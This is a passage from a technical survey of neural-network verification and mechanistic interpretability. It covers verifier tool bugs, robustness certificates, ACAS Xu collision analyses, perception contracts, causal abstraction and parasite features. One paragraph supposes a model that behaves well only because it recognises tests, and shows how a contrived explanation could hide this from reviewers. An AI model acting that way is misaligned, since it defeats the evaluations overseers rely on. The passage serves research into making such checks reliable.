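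The most serious tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which ran the verifier on each file and read its report. If the underlying prover crashed, the crash was recorded in the report's second message, but the build program read only the first. It then reported that the code being checked had passed, regardless of what that code did. This could happen in practice because the IronFleet package included incompatible library files that made the prover crash. The bug was in a few lines of text processing, not in the tool's logic.

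Fonseca and colleagues conclude that developers should test the assumptions behind a proof, starting where verified and unverified code meet. In the systems they studied, the code at these boundaries was only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of everything the proofs assumed to be correct. They built tests that duplicate and reorder packets, interrupt disk writes, produce false error messages, and check whether the verifier rejects programs it should reject. The tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They miss the crash in the verified function because they don't track the code's memory use.

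## When the verified property is not the one that matters

A correct tool can prove a property of a model that exactly matches the deployed system, and the system can still cause harm that the property doesn't rule out. The faulty traffic light, which passed the check that red never follows red, was an invented example, but researchers have found the same problem in two standard subjects of neural network verification, image classifiers and the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

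### Robustness within a distance

Most proofs about image classifiers concern *robustness*, the familiar requirement that a classifier f gives the same answer for every image within a small distance ε of a given image x:

f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The distance here is the largest change to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One reason robustness is a popular property to verify, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), is that a full specification of what such a network should do is often impractical or impossible to write, while robustness is well defined for any classifier.

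But users want correct labels. Let O(x) be the label that people would give to x. The argument from a robustness certificate to a correct answer is then a chain of equalities:

f(x′) = f(x) = O(x) = O(x′).

The verifier proves f(x′) = f(x). We know f(x) = O(x) from the test set, where people have already labelled x. Nobody proves O(x) = O(x′), the assumption that a change of at most ε never changes the correct label. If that assumption is false for some x′, the other two equalities prove that the classifier gets x′ wrong.

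*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that assigns every image the same label, which makes it perfectly robust and useless. The paper also describes a more realistic classifier that first turns each pixel pure black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. This classifier is very robust because the rounding removes most small changes. But the rounding can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4. The abstract traffic light merged green and yellow in a similar way, but here the merging happens inside the deployed system.

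An *invariance-based adversarial example* is an image x′ within ε of x that people label differently from x, but that the classifier labels the same. In the better-known kind of adversarial example, the change alters the classifier's label but not the label people give.

### Digits that people read differently

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the test image within the limit ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

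| Largest change to a pixel | Altered by | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | hand | 88% |

The raters were not simply careless, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran a published classifier with a certificate guaranteeing that, for 87% of the test images, it would keep the original label under every change up to ε = 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human raters only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but wherever it covered an image that people now read as a different digit, it guaranteed a wrong answer.

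A change of 0.4 is large enough to raise a black pixel to 0.4 and lower a white one to 0.6, which leaves little contrast between them. If the allowed change were 0.5, a classifier robust at any two images would have to give them the same label, because their average is within 0.5 of both.

Choosing a smaller ε does not solve the problem, because no single value suits every image. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new correct label. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier that gives the same label to every image within ε of x must get at least one of them wrong. If ε is smaller, the classifier may still mislabel x after a change that is larger than ε but means nothing to people, such as a slightly lighter background. A better distance measure would help only if it always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and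 colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since one could then label any new image by copying the label of its nearest known example.

They also found that, at modest values of ε, classifiers trained to resist changes smaller than 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an ordinary classifier did. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

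Certificates for colour photographs use much smaller distances. For CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues list classifiers with certificates for up to 66% of test images at ε = 2/255, or about 0.008, and up to 35% at 8/255. According to earlier work cited by Tramèr and colleagues, changes of 32/255 can already be meaningful on these photographs. Today's certificates therefore probably force few errors of this kind. They also cover very little, since moving an object slightly sideways can change many pixels by far more than 8/255.

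These experiments needed human raters to decide when the correct answer had changed. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, Dong and Qin (2026) avoid this by using a problem with provable answers. Their network has to find the *minimum spanning tree* of a graph, the lowest-weight set of links that connects all its points. Attaching extra points through one link can't change which of the old links belong to the tree, but attaching them through two links can, because this closes a loop.

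Dong and Qin trained the network in three ways to ignore attachments through one link. This reduced the share of tests in which such attachments wrongly changed its answer from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered graphs. But the network also responded less often to attachments through two links that did change the correct answer. Its response rate fell from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%. When they changed the correct answer by altering the cost of an existing link instead, the response rate stayed near 99.5%, so an evaluator who used only that test would have missed this decline. The task can be done without this trade-off. Running the conventionally trained network separately on each self-contained block of the graph removed every observed error caused by one-link attachments and preserved both response rates.

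### One decision at a time

The designers of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a large table. Researchers then compressed the table about a thousandfold into the 45 networks of the verification benchmark. Every second, one of the networks takes the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and returns one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict".

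Each of the benchmark's ten properties concerns a single decision. One of them requires a turn whenever the other aircraft, the *intruder*, is directly ahead and approaching. Verifiers have become good at checking these properties. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition settled all 186 queries, finding that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47.

But imagine a controller that orders a left turn in one second and a right turn in the next. Every decision is a turn, as the property requires, yet the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. A property of single decisions has the form

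N(s) ∈ A for every situation s in some region,

where N is the network and A is the set of acceptable advice. Avoiding collisions is a claim about what happens over time:

if sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, N(sₜ)) and s₀ is an allowed start, then sₜ is never a collision.

The function F describes how the aircraft move. It does not appear in the property of single decisions, so a proof of that property holds for any F, including one under which the aircraft collide.

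Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of aircraft and controller under assumptions that favour the system. Both aircraft fly at constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the protected aircraft follows all advice exactly and at once. A real system would have to cope with much harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

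Their method works backwards from collisions:

1. Round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network receives them. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one that matters.
2. Take all the situations in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, and divide them into small pieces.
3. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier, and keep only the situations in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision.
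4. Repeat until no earlier situations remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range.
5. Replay any collision on the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid it, make the grid finer and search again.

This resembles a refinement loop, but the rounded system does not over-approximate the original. It may be safe where the original isn't, so only the replays give evidence about the original.

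With a grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there were

4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200

pieces to check, counting positions, the speeds of the two aircraft, headings, previous advice, and whether the aircraft were approaching each other vertically. The search usually took less than a minute to find a collision that the original networks also produced.

In one of these encounters, the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. The protected aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second and is already moving out of the way. The system directs it to turn right for most of a minute, which brings it back into the intruder's path. They pass 254 feet apart, which counts as a collision and would not have happened without the system's advice.

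Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original system had a marginal collision, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart at the critical moment.

Such encounters are rare. An average of 17 in every 1.5 million random simulations at equal altitude ended in a collision. When the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million contained no collisions. The "unsafe" in the title means that collisions can happen, not that flying with the system is riskier than flying without it. The usual measure for such systems compares the number of near collisions with and without them, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions. The networks were proposed as a compressed version of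 an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that any aircraft in service is dangerous.

### Specification or abstraction?

One could object that neither case has anything to do with abstraction. The verifiers' results were correct, but people chose the wrong properties to verify. On this view, the remedy is better specifications, and the theory of sound abstraction needs no change.

Soundness concerns only the properties someone has stated, and choosing a property also means choosing what to leave out. Using a distance treats all images within ε of each other as the same. Checking a single decision leaves out the moments before and after it, as well as the aircraft. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the models used in model checking and theorem proving as "property-specific abstractions", so the property largely determines what the model contains. An engineer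 who verifies single decisions has no reason to include the physics of flight, but without it the property "the aircraft never collide" can't be stated in the model.

The objection does point to a practical difference. For aircraft, the harm is easy to define as less than 500 feet of separation, and the hard part is building and checking a model that contains it. For images, the hard part is the definition. Nobody can write down what makes a picture a 3, which is why people train classifiers. More computing power can therefore help with the aircraft problem, but not with defining a digit.

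Even Bak and Tran's closed-loop analysis can miss a collision, because it checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on, each flying at 1,200 feet per second, they move 2,400 feet relative to each other between checks. The collision zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran present this as a simplification and point to standard methods for covering the time between checks.

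### Connecting the network to the harm

A property of single decisions is still useful if someone proves that it prevents the harm. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, split the proof into two parts:

ψ(N), and for every controller f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f))).

Here Φ is the safety requirement, W is a model of the physical world, S is the ordinary software, and ψ is a property of the network N alone. A neural network verifier proves ψ(N), and a proof assistant proves the rest, which doesn't depend on the details of the network.

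One of their examples is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The network receives the current sensor reading x₀ of the car's sideways position and the previous reading x₁, and returns a change c in its sideways velocity. The property ψ is

|c + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25 whenever x₀ and x₁ are between −3.25 and 3.25.

So c must be close to −x₀ − (x₀ − x₁), which steers against both the car's offset and its latest movement. Daggitt and colleagues prove that a car with any such controller never leaves the road, provided the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is off by at most 0.25. They completed this proof in four proof assistants, and in one of them they also proved that a medical device whose state changes continuously remains safe over time.

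The ten ACAS Xu properties came without a proof of this second kind. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study on drug delivery, describes an earlier method, VerSAILLE, that provides such a proof. VerSAILLE starts from control rules already proved safe and derives the property the network must have. Its developers demonstrated it on airborne collision avoidance.

Most automatic tools for closed loops instead calculate all the states that the system can reach, step by step. According to *Vancomycert*, their approximation errors build up with each step, so they can give guarantees only for a limited time. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines this forward calculation with a backward one from the states of interest, which is difficult because it means working backwards through the network. (Bak and Tran avoided this by running the network forwards on grid points.)

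The 2026 verification competition also included closed-loop problems. According to the organisers' report, each query in one set combines the controller, the physics and a *safety certificate*, a network that marks out a region the system should never leave. The verifier has to show that every step from inside the region ends inside it, which is enough for safety at all later times. Three tools settled all 12 queries, on tasks whose state consists of two to six numbers. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone. Two tools settled all 80 of its queries, and the next best settled nine, but the proofs hold only for a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion, which replaces the equations of flight.

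### Modelling what a camera sees

The crosswind proof assumes a sensor error of at most 0.25. If the sensor is a camera feeding a neural network, nobody can derive such a limit from first principles, because that would take a mathematical description of everything the camera might see.

A *perception contract* replaces the camera and its network with a simpler description. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract M as a map from each true state x to a set M(x) of possible readings. The real readings must always fall within M(x), at least in some stated range of environments, and the vehicle must stay safe whichever reading in M(x) it receives. The contract is an over-approximation of perception and, like others, it can be too loose. If the sets are large enough to cover fog and darkness, the proof of safety may fail even for a clear day. *Scenario-based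 Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) found that a single description for all conditions was too imprecise, so it builds a separate one for each.

Perception systems usually err only some of the time, so many of these descriptions use probabilities estimated from test data. Suppose a detector misses no pedestrians in 300 independent tests. A detector with a 1% miss rate would do this about 5% of the time, so a cautious model has to allow for a miss rate of roughly 1%. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) uses confidence intervals in this way to analyse emergency braking, including a system with a realistic object detector in a driving simulator. With high probability, its results do not overstate the system's safety, provided the models of the car's control and motion are cautious too.

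Guarantees of this kind weaken over time. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) studies a *shield*, a component that blocks actions it can't show to be safe. If the shield picks an acceptable action with probability at least β, and such an action keeps the system safe with probability at least γ, then the system stays safe for H steps with probability at least

(βγ)ᴴ.

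With β and γ both equal to 0.999, this lower limit is about 82% for 100 steps and 14% for 1,000, though the real system may do much better. The guarantee also requires the perception system's true behaviour to lie within the range estimated from the data, which holds only with some probability.

All these estimates depend on where the data came from. Three hundred tests in daylight put no upper bound on the miss rate at night. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore adds a step after the proof, in which engineers check the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate.

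### Writing better specifications

Until recently, the standard file format for verification queries could not express some useful properties. The 2026 competition introduced a new version that allows several networks in one query, or several runs of the same network. An engineer can now ask directly whether two inputs that differ only in an irrelevant detail always get the same answer. Every benchmark in the competition's main track had a version in the new format.

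Someone still has to decide which properties to write. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this a persistent bottleneck, because safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations. It proposes using language models to draft formal requirements from this material, then using consistency checks, test data and human review to choose which to keep. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) describes one such tool, REACT, which turns plain-English requirements into formal ones and checks them for conflicts.

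Such tools could plausibly have produced "never come within 500 feet" from aviation documents, since the definition of a near collision was already public. They help much less with the digit classifier, because a drafted requirement that it "must recognise a 3" still has to be defined in terms of pixels, and a distance ε is the kind of definition that failed.

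## Mechanistic explanations as abstractions of a network

Researchers can study how a network works even when nobody can write down what it should do. In *mechanistic interpretability*, they try to abstract a trained network by describing its internal computation as an algorithm that people can follow.

### What it means to implement an algorithm

An algorithm can give the same answers as a network and still work differently inside. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task with four items, x₁ to x₄, where the answer is yes if the first two items and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. One algorithm works out p (whether x₁ equals x₂) and q (whether x₃ equals x₄), then compares them. Another works out only p and does everything else in a single step. Both are always right, so the answers alone can't show which of them, if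 either, a correct network follows.

*Causal abstraction* therefore compares the effects of interventions. In this sense, a network implements an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. In the usual intervention, called an *interchange intervention*, the researcher runs the algorithm on two inputs, the *base* and the *source*, then runs it on the base again with one variable set to its value from the source run.

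Suppose the base is A, A, B, C and the source is D, E, F, F. If 1 stands for "equal" and 0 for "unequal", the base has p = 1 and q = 0, the source has p = 0 and q = 1, and the answer is no for both. Copying the source's p into the base run gives p = 0 and q = 0, so the answer becomes yes. If the network implements this algorithm, copying the activations that represent p should also change its answer to yes. *PLOT* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) as the fraction of tested pairs on which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

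The researcher first has to find p in the network, and a network seldom keeps one variable in one neuron. Suppose two neurons hold h₁ = p + q and h₂ = p − q, and the later layers answer yes when |h₁ − 1| is larger than |h₂|. The base gives (1, 1) and the source gives (1, −1). Copying either neuron from the source leaves the answer at no, so neither of them is p. An *alignment map* φ translates the activations into the algorithm's variables:

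φ(h₁, h₂) = ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ − h₂)/2) = (p, q).

It turns the base into (1, 0) and the source into (0, 1). Copying the first number gives (0, 0), and translating back gives h₁ = h₂ = 0. Since |0 − 1| is larger than 0, the network now outputs yes, as the algorithm predicts.

An alignment map has to be invertible, because the researcher must translate back after the swap. The standard way to find one is *distributed alignment search*, which trains a map until swaps inside the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Most studies have allowed only linear maps, like the one above.

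### Four axioms borrowed from verification

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses the abstraction map α and the concretisation map γ from abstract interpretation. It divides the network N into steps f₁, f₂ and so on, and the explanation into the same number of steps, f₁♯, f₂♯ and so on. Let xᵢ be the network's activations after step i on input x, and let aᵢ be the explanation's output after i steps when it runs by itself from the start. The map αᵢ translates activations into the explanation's terms, γᵢ translates back, and Rᵢ runs the rest of the network after step i.

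| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | αᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ | The explanation, run from the start, agrees with the network's state after step i |
| Component equivalence | αᵢ(xᵢ) = fᵢ♯(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)) | Step i of the explanation, given the network's previous state, agrees with its next state |
| Prefix replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(aᵢ)) = N(x) | Replacing the network's first i steps with the explanation's leaves the output unchanged |
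| Component replaceability | Rᵢ(γᵢ(fᵢ♯(αᵢ₋₁(xᵢ₋₁)))) = N(x) | Replacing only step i leaves the output unchanged |

Each condition must hold at every step with probability at least 1 − ε, for inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution. Since xᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ₋₁), component equivalence is the completeness equation α(f(c)) = f♯(α(c)) from the section on false alarms, applied to single states and required to hold usually instead of always.

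Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, trained on 2-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "x or not y" can all be true at once. With ten conditions and five variables per problem, the network was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first block of the network turns the symbols into a list of conditions. In the second block, 34 neurons test the list against particular assignments from the 32 possible ways of making the five variables true or false. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons responds strongly.

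For the first block, the explanation's list matched the network's on all of the roughly 80,000 test problems, so ε is below 0.0000374 with 95% confidence. This bound applies when "x or y" and "y or x" count as the same condition. If the order matters, ε rises to 0.849. Replacing the first block with the explanation's list changed the network's answer in about 4% of cases.

The explanation for the 34 neurons has two versions. In the simple one, a neuron responds if any of a few assignments satisfies the problem. The detailed one also allows exceptions, such as "this assignment works and that one does not".

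| Limit on the error | Simple version | Detailed version |
|---|---|---|
| State of the 34 neurons | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer after replacement | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The simple version describes the neurons less accurately but preserves the network's output better, so someone who checked only outputs would prefer the less accurate description.

The second test case was a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that it turns the numbers into angles and combines them with trigonometric identities. Their explanation passed with an ε of 0.000335, which again means no mismatches in the test set. But for the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two internal states as equal if they had the same effect on everything that came later. When they instead compared the numbers in those states, rounded to one decimal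 place, ε was 1, the worst possible value. The explanation captures how the internal state affects the answer, but its internal numbers differ from the network's.

### How the axioms differ from soundness

Unlike a sound analysis, which covers every input, the axioms allow exceptions. An ε of 0.0000374 allows about 37 errors per million inputs, and those could be the inputs on which the network does harm. The figure also holds only for inputs from the tested distribution. An attacker who knows where the explanation fails can supply only those inputs, making the explanation wrong every time.

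A sound tool errs only by raising false alarms, but these explanations can also err by missing dangerous behavior. The axioms have an equals sign where the soundness condition has ⊑, and when the two sides differ, either can be the more dangerous one. An explanation of a 2-SAT network may classify a problem as satisfiable when the network doesn't, or the reverse. Similarly, an explanation of a chatbot could predict a refusal where the chatbot complies.

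Errors also accumulate differently. A chain of sound steps stays sound however long it is, whereas under the axioms the guarantee weakens with every step. Suppose each step of an explanation is wrong on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs. The explanation is right after i steps if every step so far was right, so its total error is at most

ε₀ + ε₀ + … + ε₀ = iε₀.

With an error of 1% per step, the bound for 50 steps is 50%, and from 100 steps onward it is at least 100%, so it rules nothing out. If the errors are independent, the figure for 50 steps only falls to about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Palumbo and colleagues could derive such a bound for the two replaceability axioms only by assuming that every step of the network is invertible and that γ exactly reverses α.

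This is why they check prefixes as well as single components. To show the difference, they damaged their own 2-SAT explanation by replacing each condition in its list with a random one 1% of the time. The component checks on the second and third steps gave the same results, because those checks start from the network's real state. The prefix checks detected the damage, and the error in the final answer rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

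The simple bound, which adds up the component errors, gives 28% for the damaged explanation, nearly nine times the measured error. The last step only checks whether any neuron responds, so a mistake about one neuron often doesn't change the result. The errors of the parts don't determine the error of the whole chain, so one has to measure it directly.

### An alignment for any algorithm

The axioms don't restrict what kind of function α can be. Suppose a network stores 1/x for a positive input x, but the explanation describes it as storing x. An unrestricted α can take the reciprocal, so the explanation passes. If α must be linear, the explanation fails once the test includes three different values of x, because a straight line meets the curve 1/x at no more than two points. Palumbo and colleagues note that IIA can't detect this mistake either, since swapping 1/x always has the same effect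 as swapping x.

In this example the translation does a small part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues proved that it can do nearly all of it. Their theorem is that any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions, provided the alignment map can be any invertible function within each layer:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
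2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second condition sounds strong, but they prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly satisfy it, if one ignores rounding.

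The proof shows how to build the map. Because the activations identify the input, the map can translate them into a row of numbers, each of which is enough to identify the input. Swapping the number that stands for p puts the source's number into the base's row, so the row then identifies both inputs. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activations. The two inputs determine the algorithm's output after the swap. By the third condition, some activations make the network produce that output, and the inverse map sends the combination to them. The map therefore does all of the algorithm's computation, and the network only turns the chosen activations into an output.

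Such a map amounts to an enormous lookup table, and the theorem doesn't show that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to serve as alignment maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps scored much lower in the network's third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that p and q are no longer there. With nonlinear maps the drop disappeared. On a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, the most powerful maps still reached an IIA of over 80%. (One algorithm, which merely copies x₁ before doing the rest, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to maps that were too small.)

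They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four sizes they discuss, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% for models of every size with random weights.

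These untrained models violate the theorem's fifth condition, so the problem also occurs in cases the theorem doesn't cover. They still can't complete the sentences, because the invertible map and its inverse cancel out when there is no swap. The high score comes entirely from runs in which the researcher intervened.

### No alarm

The trivial sound abstraction, "anything can happen", can't be used to show that any system is safe, so nobody could mistake it for evidence of safety. A trivial causal abstraction is easier to mistake for evidence because it fits any network, and making the map between the network and the explanation too powerful only improves the score.

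Suppose a model behaves well in every test because it recognises tests. An algorithm that behaves well without checking whether it is being tested gives the same answers on the test inputs. If the theorem's other conditions hold, some alignment map makes this algorithm a perfect causal abstraction of the model on those inputs. A reviewer who saw only the algorithm and its score would conclude that the model has no test detector. This violates the second of the five premises, that the abstraction covers everything the concrete model can do.

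According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), part of the reason is that IIA uses only the algorithm's output after an intervention, not the algorithm's variables or how they depend on each other.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without such powerful maps, a network can have many perfect explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions, so that they could check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. (There are several ways to compute it, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".)

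Méloux and colleagues tried both of the common research strategies. One is to look for a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, and then interpret its neurons. They found many circuits that reproduced XOR without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The other strategy is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found perfect implementations of both, each in more than one place.

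*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, it is also an exact abstraction of the same network rewritten in different variables, as long as the rewriting is reversible. Exactness alone therefore can't show which neurons represent a variable.

Verification can use several abstractions without conflict. If one sound analysis proves that a variable lies between 2 and 9 and another proves that it is even, both conclusions are true. But two explanations that assign different roles to the same neurons can't both describe what those neurons do. This conflict matters when an engineer has to locate a harmful step in order to remove it.

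Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. A researcher who only wants to predict or control the network can accept any explanation that lets them do so. Someone who wants to understand the network needs stricter criteria, or several different kinds of evidence that agree.

### Restricting the map

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear alignment maps. This relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that networks store information along directions in the space of activations. On the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps reached a nearly perfect score only late in training, and their scores rose with the model's ability. This pattern suggests that the scores are reliable, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. They also found cases where linear maps scored higher than the model's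 accuracy on the task.

The hypothesis doesn't hold for everything, either. Sutter and colleagues cite work showing that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. A linear map could miss information in such a shape, but with an unrestricted map, researchers can find whatever they are looking for. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and know of no principled way to choose how much to restrict the map.

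A newer result shows that even linear maps can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron g that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1). Nothing else in the model uses g. A separate quantity n determines whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). To put invented numbers on this, let every subject be singular, so that n is always −1, and take the linear alignment map

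φ(g, n) = (g, n − g).

For "the man", the map gives (−1, 0). Copying the first number from "the woman" changes this to (1, 0), which translates back to g = 1 and n = 1, so the model now produces a plural verb. The link between gender and number exists only in the map, but a researcher could conclude from this result that the model makes verbs plural for women.

They call such a link a *parasite feature*. It requires one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, but the two can be unrelated. They prove that if the inputs separate clearly enough, some invertible linear map always connects the two directions. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, the most restricted linear maps in common use.

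They also found a parasite that is more believable than the example about gender and verbs. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and researchers had suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so if the model uses such a variable, copying its "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone failed to find the variable, but rotations followed by a linear map on just two dimensions succeeded in most of the cases at the best layer.

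Sutter, Yao and colleagues then found that one direction within those two dimensions separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another, at right angles to it, moved the answer up or down by ten. When they removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. So the model hardly seems to need these two dimensions for addition, though models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

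### Other tests

The 2026 study suggests two checks that IIA leaves out: removing the supposed variable to see whether the network still performs the task, and mapping which activations lead to which outputs. For real subject-verb agreement, activations for singular subjects were already in the region that produces singular verbs, and those for plural subjects were in the region that produces plural verbs. For the two parasites, activations for all the unaltered inputs were in a region where nothing changed, and only the intervention moved them out of it.

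Testing on unfamiliar inputs also helps, because it exposes a map that has memorised particular inputs. The perfect scores on Pythia came from new test sentences that reused names from the map's training data. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used new names, IIA was low. A parasite feature is harder to catch this way, because gender separates new sentences as well as old ones.

Another option is to limit the map's complexity and report the score at each level. Researchers had the same debate about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable off a network's activations, and never settled how complex a probe should be. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any set of activations. This makes it harder to turn a faint signal into a large change in output. It doesn't exclude all parasites, because the stricter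 theorem applies to rotations, which never lengthen anything.

Some proposals from 2026 improve the measurement instead. A single IIA figure doesn't show where the failures are, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which the explanation holds completely. This is closer to verification, which gives a verdict for a stated region, although the groups are based on tested inputs rather than a proof covering all inputs. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) requires each variable to have a separate part of the system, changes several variables at once, and penalises maps that assume away a real influence. It states that these steps reduce but do not eliminate the problem of contrived maps.

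*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) aims to provide error estimates that stay valid even if the researcher checks the results along the way and decides when to stop. It also treats the rule for translating interventions as part of the explanation under test, so a reader can see what the score depends on. But better statistics can't correct for a map that computes the algorithm itself. If the map is powerful enough, a statistically valid estimate could still indicate that an untrained network follows the algorithm.

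## What replacement models miss, and explanations with guarantees

A researcher needs a candidate algorithm to test an alignment map, but nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers therefore often train a *replacement model*, a network with more readable internal parts that stands in for part of the original. They derive their explanation from the replacement, so the explanation is only as good as the replacement's match to the original.

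### The part that gets lost

For each word or word fragment in a text, a language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this list h has 768 entries, and single entries seldom have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* translates h into a much longer list of *features* (24,576 of them in one version for GPT-2) and then back:

SAE(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ h.

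Training sets the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The function φ, for example ReLU, returns 0 for most features, so usually only a few dozen are active at once. Another language model then gives each feature a short label, such as "mold growth and health implications", that summarises the texts that activate it. A *transcoder* has the same structure, but it takes the input to one of the model's multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts that process each word separately, and predicts that MLP's output.

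The reconstruction is never exact. It leaves an error e = h − SAE(h), and a researcher who runs the model on SAE(h) instead of h discards e. The researcher can also add e back for each input. The model then behaves as before, but part of its computation depends on e, which nobody has interpreted.

*Loss recovered*, one of the usual scores for an autoencoder according to *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), measures how well the model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces a layer's output. Suppose the model's average prediction loss is 3, rises to 10 when a researcher sets the layer's output to zero, and is 3.35 with the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 1 − 0.35/7, or 95%, of the loss. Because this score is an average over ordinary text, the missing 5% could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from complete failure on a few inputs.

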